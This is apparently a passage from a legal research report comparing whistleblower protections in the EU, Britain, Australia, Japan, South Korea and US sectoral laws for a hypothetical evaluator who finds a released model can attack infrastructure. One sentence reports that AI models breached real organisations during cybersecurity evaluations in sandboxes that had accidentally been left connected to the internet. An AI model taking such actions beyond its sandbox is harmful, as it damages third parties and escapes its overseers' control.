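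Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and each member state must designate authorities to receive reports. The Directive encourages workers to report to their employer first where that is safe and likely to work, but does not require it. The evaluator could go straight to an authority, which she usually could not do under New York's section 740.

| Who receives the report | Acknowledgement | Feedback | Further conditions for protection |
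|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer | 7 days | 3 months | None |
| A national authority | 7 days | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | None |
| The EU's AI Office | 7 working days | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | None |
| The press or the public | Not applicable | Not applicable | An emergency, a failure to act in time, or good reason to distrust the authorities |

Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A worker who reports anonymously still has full protection if her employer later identifies her. Recipients must keep a worker's identity confidential, and national law must penalise those who don't.

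The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened its own channel on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from anyone professionally connected to such a developer. The evaluator can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving her name. AIWI, which helped draft the channel's policies, reports that three staff members receive all submissions and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details. It acknowledges that it can't verify how the policies work in practice. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office aims to tell whistleblowers within fourteen working days whether it can handle their case.

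She should avoid using the AI Office's complaints tool by mistake. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool requires a name and contact details and excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, including Article 55.

The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office's channel existed. The AI Office is the better recipient for this report because it enforces the duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules, dates the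 Office's first formal requests to model developers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. An insider could tell the Office which test report to request.

No figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool appear to be public.

### Going to the press

Article 15 of the Directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, which American law almost never does. A worker may go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline for feedback. She may go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She may also do so if she has good reason to expect retaliation for going to the authorities, or to think they won't deal with the breach effectively, for instance because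 someone may destroy the evidence.

The emergency rule fits the evaluator's case, because the company has already released the model and she has seen the attack work. Waiting for the AI Office could take six months. But member states have enacted Article 15 differently, and Koivula and Koch note that many treat going public as a last resort. She should therefore ask a local lawyer before contacting a journalist.

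The Directive gives much less protection to someone who privately consults an outside researcher, as Mikita Balesni did with Ryan Greenblatt. The researcher is neither an employer nor an authority, and a private conversation does not make information public. The researcher might count as someone helping the person to report, but that would protect the researcher from retaliation without clearly protecting what the person disclosed in the conversation.

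### Dismissal, contracts and defamation

Article 21 deals with punishment at work, breach of contract and defamation together.

If the company dismisses her, the evaluator need only prove that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the report was the reason, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence for its defence, whereas the Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. Member states must also provide full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary court orders during the case.

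A confidentiality agreement can't make her liable for a report if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. She can't sign these rights away, even in an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. The Directive also protects her from liability for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. It would normally protect her if she copied a test report that she was allowed to read, but not if she broke into an executive's email.

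Article 21(7) of the EU Whistleblower Directive extends immunity to lawsuits for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy, data protection violations and disclosure of trade secrets, while American anti-retaliation laws generally contain no express immunity from defamation claims. A whistleblower who is sued can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. To qualify, she must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, used a permitted channel, and reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Koivula and Koch add that a disclosure of trade secrets must serve the public interest, but the Directive's text contains no separate public-interest condition.

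The necessity condition limits what she should include. Suppose she writes to the AI Office that the company knew about the successful attack when it told the public that the model posed no serious cyber risk. She probably has immunity even if the executives never saw her results, as long as she had good reason to think they had. If she adds that one of the executives is a drunk, he can sue her over that remark because it reveals no breach. The same condition would make it very risky to publish the prompts that reproduce the attack, since a newspaper can report the danger without them.

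An honest but careless evaluator may have less protection in Europe than in the United States. In an American court, a company that is a public figure would have to prove actual malice. Under the Directive, she loses her immunity if her belief was unreasonable, and then has to defend herself under national defamation law. In Ireland, for example, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true.

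The immunity doesn't stop a company from suing, and she may still need a lawyer to get the case dismissed. States must penalise those who bring vexatious proceedings against whistleblowers, and must offer whistleblowers free, independent advice and, in some cases, legal aid. The Directive does not override rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality, so she should not send an authority the legal advice her company received.

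States must also penalise anyone who knowingly reports or publishes false information, and must provide a way to compensate people harmed by it. This rule does not penalise honest mistakes. The people she accuses keep the presumption of innocence and a right to be heard, and the authorities must protect their identities during an investigation.

### Dangers that break no EU law

The Directive does not protect a worker who reports a danger that no listed EU law addresses, though member states may choose to do so. Such reports might concern a purely military AI system, which the AI Act excludes, or a researcher's fear about what models will be able to do in two years.

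Protection is less clear for reports of dangers that arise during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. If the evaluator reports her results while the company is still deciding whether to release the model, the company could argue that no breach has happened or is likely. Once the company has set a release date and refused to improve the safeguards, she can report a breach that is very likely to occur.

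The same question would arise for an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations in similar incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security attributes these incidents to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The Act's exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and an employee could argue that testing in an environment connected to the internet counts as such testing. The company would answer that it had intended the test to be isolated.

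This uncertainty is probably a bigger problem for the AI Office than for the employee. The Office has to show that the Act applied before it can fine anyone, but the employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it did, which should not be hard to show while the law is unsettled.

### Uneven national laws

By July 2025, all member states had passed laws to carry out the Directive, several of them years late. In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. A 2024 Commission report found that several national laws fell short, including in the breaches they covered and the protection they gave people against retaliation.

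These shortcomings matter because a worker normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer. She depends on national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Some states may have been slow to add the AI Act to the laws their whistleblower statutes cover. The evaluator could argue that Article 87 is part of an EU regulation, which applies directly without a national statute. Her company could reply that Article 87 merely refers to a directive, which binds only states. No court appears to have decided the point.

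Practical help also varies by country. In Belgium, a public institute offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and financial support. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland, where several large AI developers have their European headquarters, had not designated an authority to receive reports about AI. Employees there could still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office for whistleblowers, or to the AI Office.

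### Staff outside the Union

Most people who test advanced models work in the United States or Britain. The AI Office accepts their reports, which may be worth sending because the office has technical staff and can act against an American company that sells its models in Europe. But AIWI warns that an employee in California would have no EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch write that the Directive does cover people working abroad under an EU employment contract and people based in the EU under a foreign one.

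A Californian evaluator could also have less protection if she reports to the EU's AI Office than if she reports at home. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk to certain outside authorities, but the AI Office is not one of them, and section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of the AI Act. The federal immunity for trade secrets almost certainly applies only to disclosures to American officials. Her company could therefore dismiss her and sue her under her NDA for sending the AI Office a document that she could safely have sent to California officials.

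She would be safer reporting to California or federal authorities first and taking legal advice before sending anything to Brussels. AIWI suggests that some Americans who write to the AI Office may also qualify for protection through the SEC, but they would have to report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC separately.

Some developers have voluntarily accepted a broader standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which says that companies with a healthy safety culture do not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The code does not distinguish between workers inside and outside the Union. But it offers this standard only as an example of good practice, and it gives a dismissed worker no right to sue.

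### The anti-SLAPP Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* protects people sued for speaking on matters of public interest, and Linklaters' *New EU legislation targets strategic lawsuits seeking to curtail public participation* lists whistleblowers among them. Courts must be able to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early. If a lawsuit is abusive, they can also order the company to pay the defendant's costs and impose a penalty on it.

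The anti-SLAPP Directive would matter most to an evaluator who falls outside the Whistleblowing Directive, perhaps because she went to a newspaper without meeting the conditions in Article 15. If what she said was plainly true, the court could quickly dismiss a defamation claim. A claim that she broke her NDA would be harder to dismiss, because she did reveal confidential information, so the claim would not be manifestly unfounded. The anti-SLAPP Directive also does not apply to arbitration or criminal cases, and defamation is still a crime in several member states.

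The directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications, as eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains. A case counts as cross-border unless both sides live or are based in the same country as the court and everything else relevant to the dispute is also there. A dispute between an Irish subsidiary and its Irish employee over a model that an American parent company sells across Europe would therefore probably qualify. If a French start-up sued a French engineer over a product sold only in France, the engineer would have to rely on ordinary French law.

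Member states had to enact the anti-SLAPP Directive by 7 May 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1069*, but it is unclear how many did. The Directive does not bind Denmark, according to EAPIL's *SLAPPs Directive Adopted* (2024).

The Directive also offers some protection against lawsuits in the United States. Mondaq's *EU Anti-SLAPP Directive* explains that EU courts must refuse to recognise a foreign judgment that results from a manifestly unfounded or abusive claim against public participation. Someone who lives in the EU can also sue at home for the damage and costs of an abusive foreign lawsuit. Member states may make her wait until the foreign case ends, but the Dutch government has announced that it will not. If an AI company brought an abusive suit in California against an evaluator living in Amsterdam, she could ask a Dutch court for compensation before the American case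 ended.

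## How do the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea differ?

British and Australian law protect some reports of dangers that break no law, while Japanese and South Korean law protect only reports of breaches of listed statutes. Australia, Japan and South Korea all limit a company's power to claim damages over a protected report, but a British worker sued for defamation has to rely on the ordinary defences.

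### What British workers may report

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects their staff in Britain by adding whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Northern Ireland has its own similar rules.

The 1998 Act lets workers report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment from 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest.

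The health and safety category does not require a breach of law or a minimum number of casualties, and the danger can be in any country. It should cover the evaluator if she reasonably believes the attacks could cut off power to hospitals. If she expects only financial damage, she could argue that users are likely to commit crimes with the model, since the Act does not require the offender to be her employer. But an appeal tribunal held in 2003 that "likely" means more probable than not, so a mere possibility would not be enough.

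She could report the false account of the tests more easily, because it may breach a legal obligation. Even if it doesn't, she could argue that it deliberately conceals a danger. No American statute discussed so far allows that second argument.

The Act covers employees, other workers and agency staff. A red-teamer whom a staffing agency supplies to a developer can usually claim against the developer. A freelancer who runs her own genuine business usually can't, and neither can an academic or a volunteer. An employee of an outside testing firm has protection against her own firm. She is also protected if she reports directly to the developer, provided she reasonably believes the developer is mainly responsible for the problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect that report.

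### Whom they may tell

The conditions become stricter as the report moves further from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker must reasonably believe | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer, or her own lawyer when she seeks advice | The information tends to show a listed wrong or danger, and reporting it is in the public interest | None |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator | The same, and that the information is substantially true and within the recipient's remit | None |
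| Anyone else, such as a journalist or an outside researcher | The same, and that the information is substantially true | She doesn't act for personal gain, and telling this recipient is reasonable. She has also already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fears retaliation, or reasonably fears the loss of evidence where no prescribed person exists |
| Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious matter | The same, and that the information is substantially true | She doesn't act for personal gain, and telling this recipient is reasonable |

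The evaluator may already have met one of the conditions for telling an outsider by giving her results to her manager. A tribunal would then consider whom she told, how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and how the company had responded. She could also go straight to an outsider if the matter were exceptionally serious. The UK government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the law does not define "exceptionally serious", so she could not be sure beforehand that a tribunal would agree that the matter qualified.

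The outsider doesn't have to be a journalist. If a British researcher privately told an outside expert about a danger, as Mikita Balesni discussed a safety proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, a tribunal might well find that more reasonable than telling a newspaper. American law and the EU Directive give such a conversation little or no protection.

Going to a regulator is harder than it should be because no UK regulator is responsible for AI in general. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists the prescribed recipients. Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes reports about services that the Online Safety Act covers, the Information Commissioner about data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority about harm to consumers.

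The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports of dangers to the public from people's work, but only in industries where it enforces the law, and local councils normally enforce it in offices. An evaluator in a London office who finds that a model can attack power grids might therefore have to report it to the borough council. She would do better to write to a member of the House of Commons, who may receive reports on any matter in the list, although an MP has no power to inspect a model.

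An order amending the UK's list of prescribed persons took effect on 2 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package*, 2026). The Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, joined the list that day (SIA, 2026), but no AI body appears to have joined.

The list doesn't include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A worker who writes to it must therefore meet the same conditions as one who tells a journalist. The AI Security Institute also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The report called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to give access to their models and set conditions for releasing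 them.

### Gag clauses and retaliation

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer, including an employment contract or severance agreement, as far as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. Because it covers every protected disclosure, it can override an NDA even when she goes to the press. But if a tribunal finds that going to the press was unreasonable, she loses her protection from retaliation and the NDA binds her.

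Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* also lets a worker claim against colleagues who retaliate. The employer is liable for the retaliation unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) adds that a dismissed employee needs no minimum length of service to claim and that the usual cap on compensation does not apply. Uncapped compensation matters in the AI industry because so much of its pay is in equity.

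In the United Kingdom, an employee claiming she was dismissed for whistleblowing must show that her report was the only or main reason. For lesser harm, such as demotion, the Court of Appeal held in 2011 that the report need only have materially influenced the employer. Retaliation can therefore be easier to prove after a demotion than after a dismissal. A dismissed worker has an easier test to meet in California, where the report need only have been a contributing factor.

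### Defamation in England and Wales

English defamation law favours the company more than American law does. The evaluator has to prove that her statement was substantially true, and the company does not have to prove that she was careless. The actual malice rule does not apply, however famous the company is.

The Defamation Act 2013 makes it harder for companies to sue. A claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to its reputation, and a business must also show serious financial loss. The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that serious harm depends on the statement's actual or probable effects, so an AI company whose sales and investment kept growing after the evaluator's post might fail this test. An executive she named would not have to show financial loss.

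The Act also protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the speaker reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A whistleblower who got a fact wrong could rely on this defence, but a court would examine what she did to check the fact.

The defence can also expire. In a 2019 talk, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr said Arron Banks, a major donor to the Brexit campaign, had lied about his contacts with the Russian government. The High Court accepted her public-interest defence for the period up to April 2020, by which time official findings had undermined her claim. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the talk's continued publication online after that date. She had to pay £35,000 in damages and much more in legal costs. If the evaluator learned that the executives she accused had never seen her results, she would need to correct her post promptly.

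A confidential report is safer because the evaluator would normally have qualified privilege when telling a manager or regulator who has a duty to deal with the problem. She would lose that privilege if she didn't honestly believe what she wrote or if she acted mainly from an improper motive. A complaint to the police has absolute privilege. The 1998 Act itself gives her no immunity from defamation claims, even if her report is a protected disclosure.

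England's anti-SLAPP law covers only speech about economic crime. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 provides for courts to dismiss abusive claims early if the speaker was exposing an offence such as fraud. An accusation that a company deceived its investors might qualify, but a warning about cyberattacks would not. Parliament left the procedure to court rules, and it is unclear whether those rules are in force.

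A UK bill to protect people from abusive lawsuits over any matter of public interest failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. In September 2025, Protect (2025), a whistleblowing charity, was still asking the government to protect whistleblowers from such lawsuits.

### Proposals for reform in Britain

The UK government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law on 12 October 2026, and it closes on 8 January 2027. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the consultation asks whether the listed categories cover AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure.

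The existing disclosure categories already cover many threats to public safety, because most such threats endanger someone's health. The clearest gap is an attack that would cause enormous economic damage without hurting anyone. But adding a new category would do little for an evaluator who still had no competent regulator to report to.

The consultation also asks whether to drop the requirement that a worker who goes to a regulator must believe her information is substantially true. That would help an evaluator with one worrying result that she has not yet been able to repeat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) lists several other proposals:

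- private employers with at least 50 staff would have to set up reporting procedures and follow up on reports;
- a dismissed whistleblower would have 14 days, instead of 7, to ask a tribunal for interim relief, which usually keeps her pay going until it decides her case;
- the government would help workers find the right recipient among more than 90 prescribed persons, preferably with an AI-assisted tool.

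Protection might also extend to non-executive directors and some self-employed people. Withers reports that the government sees a stronger case for certain self-employed people than for volunteers, which is encouraging for freelance red-teamers.

The UK government doubts that Britain needs an independent body to guide whistleblowers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. Labour MP Gareth Snell proposed such a body in his Office of the Whistleblower Bill of December 2024. It would set standards for employers, direct investigations and order redress for whistleblowers, according to Devonshires' *A Wind Of Change Is Blowing* (2025). Similar bills in 2020 and 2021 failed before their second reading, the first full debate on a bill. No recent progress on Snell's bill appears to be public, and Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing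 Reform* (2026) mentions it only as one of the proposals that preceded the government's consultation.

### Australia

Australia's Corporations Act 2001 gives the evaluator the strongest immunity from lawsuits of the four countries, but she has to choose carefully whom she reports to first. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019* rewrote the Corporations Act's whistleblower provisions, which now protect current and former employees, officers, suppliers and suppliers' staff. Both a freelance red-teamer and an employee of a testing firm therefore qualify.

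A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or an improper state of affairs. Whistleblowing Service's *Whistleblower rights and protections* lists conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system" separately from breaches of law. The evaluator could therefore report the model's release as dangerous without identifying a law the company broke.

An evaluator in Australia can tell the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, or the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. Neither is an AI safety regulator. Inside the company, she can tell an officer, a senior manager, an auditor or someone the company has authorised to receive reports, according to Gadens' *New whistleblowing laws* (2019). The list doesn't include ordinary team leaders, so an evaluator who tells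 only her immediate boss, as most people would, may have no protection under this Act.

Australian law also protects some reports to journalists and members of parliament, but only if the whistleblower has already reported to ASIC, APRA or another prescribed authority. AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) sets out two routes, one of which is a public interest disclosure. To use it, the whistleblower must wait at least 90 days after the first report, have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting on it, and reasonably believe that going public is in the public interest.

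She can make an emergency disclosure without waiting, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a substantial and imminent danger to someone's health or safety, or to the environment. In both cases she must first tell the authority in writing what she intends to do, and then reveal no more than necessary. If a dangerous model is already on the market, she could in principle report to ASIC, send the notice and speak to a journalist on the same day.

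Neither route covers a post on social media or a conversation with an outside researcher. If she spoke to a journalist anonymously, she would also depend on the law that protects journalists' sources. *In the Public Interest* (Ananian-Welsh, Cronin and Greste, 2021) examines that law alongside whistleblower law.

In Australia, a protected whistleblower is immune from civil, criminal and administrative liability for making the disclosure, and the company can't enforce a contract against her for making it. This defeats claims for defamation and breach of an NDA. Even without this protection, most companies with ten or more employees can't sue for defamation. They can still sue for injurious falsehood, which is harder because they must prove falsity, malice and financial loss, and executives can sue for defamation in their own names.

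The immunity in Australia's Corporations Act may not cover how an evaluator collects her evidence. Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official, secretly recorded conversations and photographed taxpayers' records before he reported aggressive debt collection. In 2024 a South Australian appeals court held that a similar immunity, in the law for public servants, protected his report but not the recordings and photographs he made beforehand. A court could read the Corporations Act the same way, so an evaluator should get legal advice before she copies test records.

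In Australia, retaliating against a whistleblower or revealing her identity can be a crime, and the maximum civil penalty for a company is more than A$16 million. In 2025, a federal court ordered the coal producer TerraCom to pay A$7.5 million in the first penalty case ASIC brought under these rules. A whistleblower had alleged that the company falsified the results of coal-quality tests, and TerraCom harmed him by publicly dismissing his claims as false. An AI company that publicly called the evaluator a liar would run a similar risk.

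### Japan

Employers in Japan have faced criminal penalties for retaliation since 1 December 2026, when the 2025 amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act took effect. Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) dates the accompanying guidelines for companies to 31 March. WeMoral's *Japanese whistleblower protection law adds criminal penalties* explains that, before the amendments, a retaliatory dismissal could be cancelled under the Act but the employer could not be punished.

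In Japan, someone who dismisses or disciplines a worker for a protected report now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and the company faces a fine of up to ¥30 million. The company's maximum fine is less than half the median pay Ganz and Koch cite for an Anthropic engineer, so the threat of its managers being prosecuted would deter a large developer more than the fine. Baker McKenzie's *Japan* also describes a presumption that dismissal or discipline within a year of the report was retaliation. For a report made outside the company, the year starts when the employer learns of it. The presumption and the penalties don't apply if the company moves the evaluator to dull work or withholds her bonus.

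The amendments also extend protection to freelancers with a current or recently expired contract, and void agreements that obstruct lawful reports. They prohibit employers from trying, without good reason, to identify a whistleblower, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. California's SB 53 has no express ban of this kind.

A case in Hyogo prefecture shows why such a ban matters. In March 2024 a senior official there sent journalists and others an anonymous document accusing the governor of bullying staff and other misconduct. The prefecture traced it to him and suspended him, and he died that July. An independent committee later concluded that the search for the author had been illegal.

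The Act's main weakness for AI safety is the limited range of wrongdoing it covers. According to WeMoral, it lists roughly 490 laws and protects only reports of conduct that can lead to criminal penalties or fines under them. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties, so a worker who reported a breach of it would have no protection even if it were on the list. The evaluator could not gain protection by reporting the danger alone, but she might be able to report the false account of the tests under laws against misleading consumers or investors.

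A worker can report a listed breach to her employer, to an authority with power over the matter or, under stricter conditions, to an outsider such as a journalist. To report to a journalist, she needs reasonable grounds for her belief and a further reason, such as an imminent danger to life, a well-founded fear of dismissal, or her employer's failure to tell her within 20 days of a written report that it will investigate.

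In Japan, employers have been barred since 2022 from claiming damages for losses caused by a protected report. This rule binds the business but does not clearly stop an executive from suing personally. Defamation is also a crime in Japan, punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the statement is true. The speaker escapes punishment if the statement was true, concerned a matter of public interest and had a purely public purpose. In 1969 the Supreme Court extended this defence to speakers who wrongly believed their statement was true because of reliable evidence. Japan has no anti-SLAPP statute.

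### South Korea

South Korea's Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act lets anyone report, so a freelancer, an academic and a testing firm's employee can all qualify. It also counts the cancellation of a service contract as retaliation.

In South Korea, as in Japan, the report must concern a breach of a listed statute. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *공익신고자 보호법* (2011), the original text of the Act, defines a reportable act as one that harms the public and can lead to criminal punishment or certain administrative sanctions under a statute listed in its appendix. The Act covers breaches that have happened or may happen. It does not protect a whistleblower who knew, or could have known, that her report was false.

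South Korean legislators have extended the Act's list of statutes several times. The list grew from 180 statutes in 2011 to 471, according to *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), a commentary by the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which administers the Act. In November 2020 alone, it grew from 284 to 467, according to *공익신고자 보호법 주요 개정사항*, an official summary of amendments.

That count predates South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, and it is unclear whether legislators have since added the Act to the list. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that legislators passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, some due to take effect in January 2026 and others on 21 July.

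Whether the AI Basic Act is on the list matters because it requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks. If the Act is listed, the evaluator could argue that releasing the model with weak safeguards breached that duty, much as she could under the EU's AI Act. If it isn't, she would have to rely on another listed statute, such as one on misleading advertising, and could report only the false account of the tests.

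She could report to the head of the company, a regulator, the police, prosecutors or the Commission. Since 2018 she has also been able to report through a lawyer without giving her name. The Act does not protect a report to the press.

South Korean courts presume that harm to a whistleblower within two years of a report was retaliation, a period twice as long as Japan's. The Commission's commentary cites a Seoul High Court judgment that makes this presumption very hard to rebut. The employer must show that it had a clear reason to take the same action even without the events surrounding the report. If the evaluator quarrelled with her manager over the release and then reported it, the company could not easily cite the quarrel to justify dismissing her.

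A manager who dismisses a whistleblower can receive up to three years in prison, and anyone who reveals the whistleblower's identity can receive up to five. The Commission can order the employer to reinstate her. The company can't claim damages over a protected report, and since July 2021 the Commission has been able to give the court its opinion if a company tries.

In South Korea, criminal law is a greater threat to someone who goes public. Publicly making a factual statement that damages someone's reputation can lead to up to two years in prison even if the statement is true, and up to five years if the speaker knew it was false. The maximum terms are longer for online statements made with intent to defame. A true statement made solely in the public interest is not punishable, but the speaker may have to go through a police investigation before that defence succeeds. The Constitutional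 Court upheld the offence by five votes to four in 2021. President Lee Jae-myung asked his justice ministry in November 2025 to consider abolishing it for true statements, but no repeal appears to have taken effect.

An evaluator who posted genuine test results on X could face a criminal complaint in Seoul, even though their truth would be a complete defence to defamation in San Francisco. A confidential report to the Commission carries much less risk, because the offence requires a public statement.

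### The four countries compared

| | United Kingdom | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger without illegality | Yes, if it threatens health, safety or the environment | Yes, if it threatens the public or the financial system | No | No |
| Contractors | Agency workers, but usually not genuine freelancers | Yes, including suppliers' staff | Yes, including freelancers since December 2026 | Yes, anyone |
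| Press disclosure | Yes, if reasonable and other conditions are met | Only after a report to an authority | Yes, on conditions, for breaches of listed laws | No |
| Defamation immunity | None | Yes, for making the disclosure | The employer can't claim damages, but criminal law still applies | The company can't claim damages, but criminal law still applies |
| Sanctions for retaliation | Uncapped compensation for dismissal, but no fine or prison | Compensation, civil penalties and criminal punishment | For dismissal or discipline, up to six months in prison, or a company fine of up to ¥30 million | For dismissal, up to three years in prison; the Commission can also order reinstatement |

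## Which models from aviation, nuclear power and finance could be applied to AI?

Legislators could copy several of these models before the United States has an AI regulator. For example, a railroad law protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Financial rewards would be harder to copy because they are paid from fines, and no authority can fine a company for a danger that is legal.

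### AIR21 and the Barnett case

AIR21, the aviation whistleblower statute that Congress passed in 2000, now covers employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers. The statutory text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about an alleged violation of aviation safety law. The statute doesn't mention danger separately from violations, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the design, manufacture and operation of aircraft in such detail that a dangerous practice usually breaks some rule.

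John Barnett was a quality manager at the Boeing factory in South Carolina that assembles the 787 Dreamliner. Tully (2024) reports in *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* that Barnett objected to mechanics inspecting their own work and warned that sharp titanium slivers were falling onto wiring under the passenger floor. He also said that a quarter of the 300 emergency oxygen cylinders he tested had failed.

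Boeing said its engineers had found that the issues he raised did not affect safety. But FAA audits found slivers in all ten aircraft they covered, and Boeing later confirmed and fixed faults in some of the oxygen equipment.

Barnett said his managers punished him by giving him a failing performance mark, moving him to a storage area for defective parts, and obstructing his applications for other jobs. Boeing's lawyers responded with emails in which managers praised his technical work and criticised how he dealt with people. *Barnett v. Boeing 2021 AIR 00007 First Amended Complaint* (2024) dates his retaliation complaint to 16 January 2017.

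AIR21 gives the Labor Department 60 days to investigate a complaint. Wilson and colleagues report that the department took nearly four years in Barnett's case. It found for Boeing, and Barnett appealed to an administrative law judge, who refused Boeing's request to dismiss the case. Barnett testified for two days in March 2024 and was found dead on the morning of the third day. The authorities ruled his death a suicide.

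In September 2025 Boeing agreed to pay his family at least $50,000 over his death, while denying responsibility. Insurance Journal reports that a separate, confidential settlement ended the retaliation claim, so nobody will rule on whether Boeing retaliated.

Under AIR21, the Department of Labor faces no consequence for missing its deadline, and the worker can't then move her case to federal court, which Sarbanes-Oxley would allow. Whistleblower Network News' *Boeing Whistleblower’s Family Files Wrongful Death Lawsuit* cites advocates who blame the delays partly on understaffing, which would also affect an AI statute that relied on the same department. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows AIR21's complaint procedure but lets workers go to court after 180 days, and Barnett's seven-year wait is the best argument for keeping that clause.

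### Nuclear power and the railroads

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers the staff of nuclear operators, licence applicants and their contractors. Like AIR21, it protects reports of alleged violations. AI law could usefully copy another of its rules. Under the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, the nuclear regulator may not delay action on a serious safety hazard because the person who reported it has a retaliation case pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the regulator must ignore that finding when it judges whether the hazard exists.

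If an AI company proved that it had dismissed the evaluator for rudeness, she would lose her job. Under a rule like this, the authorities would still have to consider whether the model she evaluated could attack a power grid.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has its own rule against employment agreements and settlements that discourage protected reports. It can fine a plant's operator or restrict its licence for retaliation, and it keeps inspectors at every operating plant. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained of retaliation, the NRC ordered the operator to accept outside oversight of how it handled employees' safety concerns. A regulator with the power to keep an AI product off the market would deter companies far more than a $10,000 fine under SB 53.

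Railroad workers have the protection that an AI evaluator needs most. The Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA), whose whistleblower provision OSHA enforces, forbids a railroad to punish an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". The employee doesn't have to identify a broken rule, and the statute sets no minimum number of casualties. Bullock and Arnold cite it as a precedent for protecting people who report dangers from AI.

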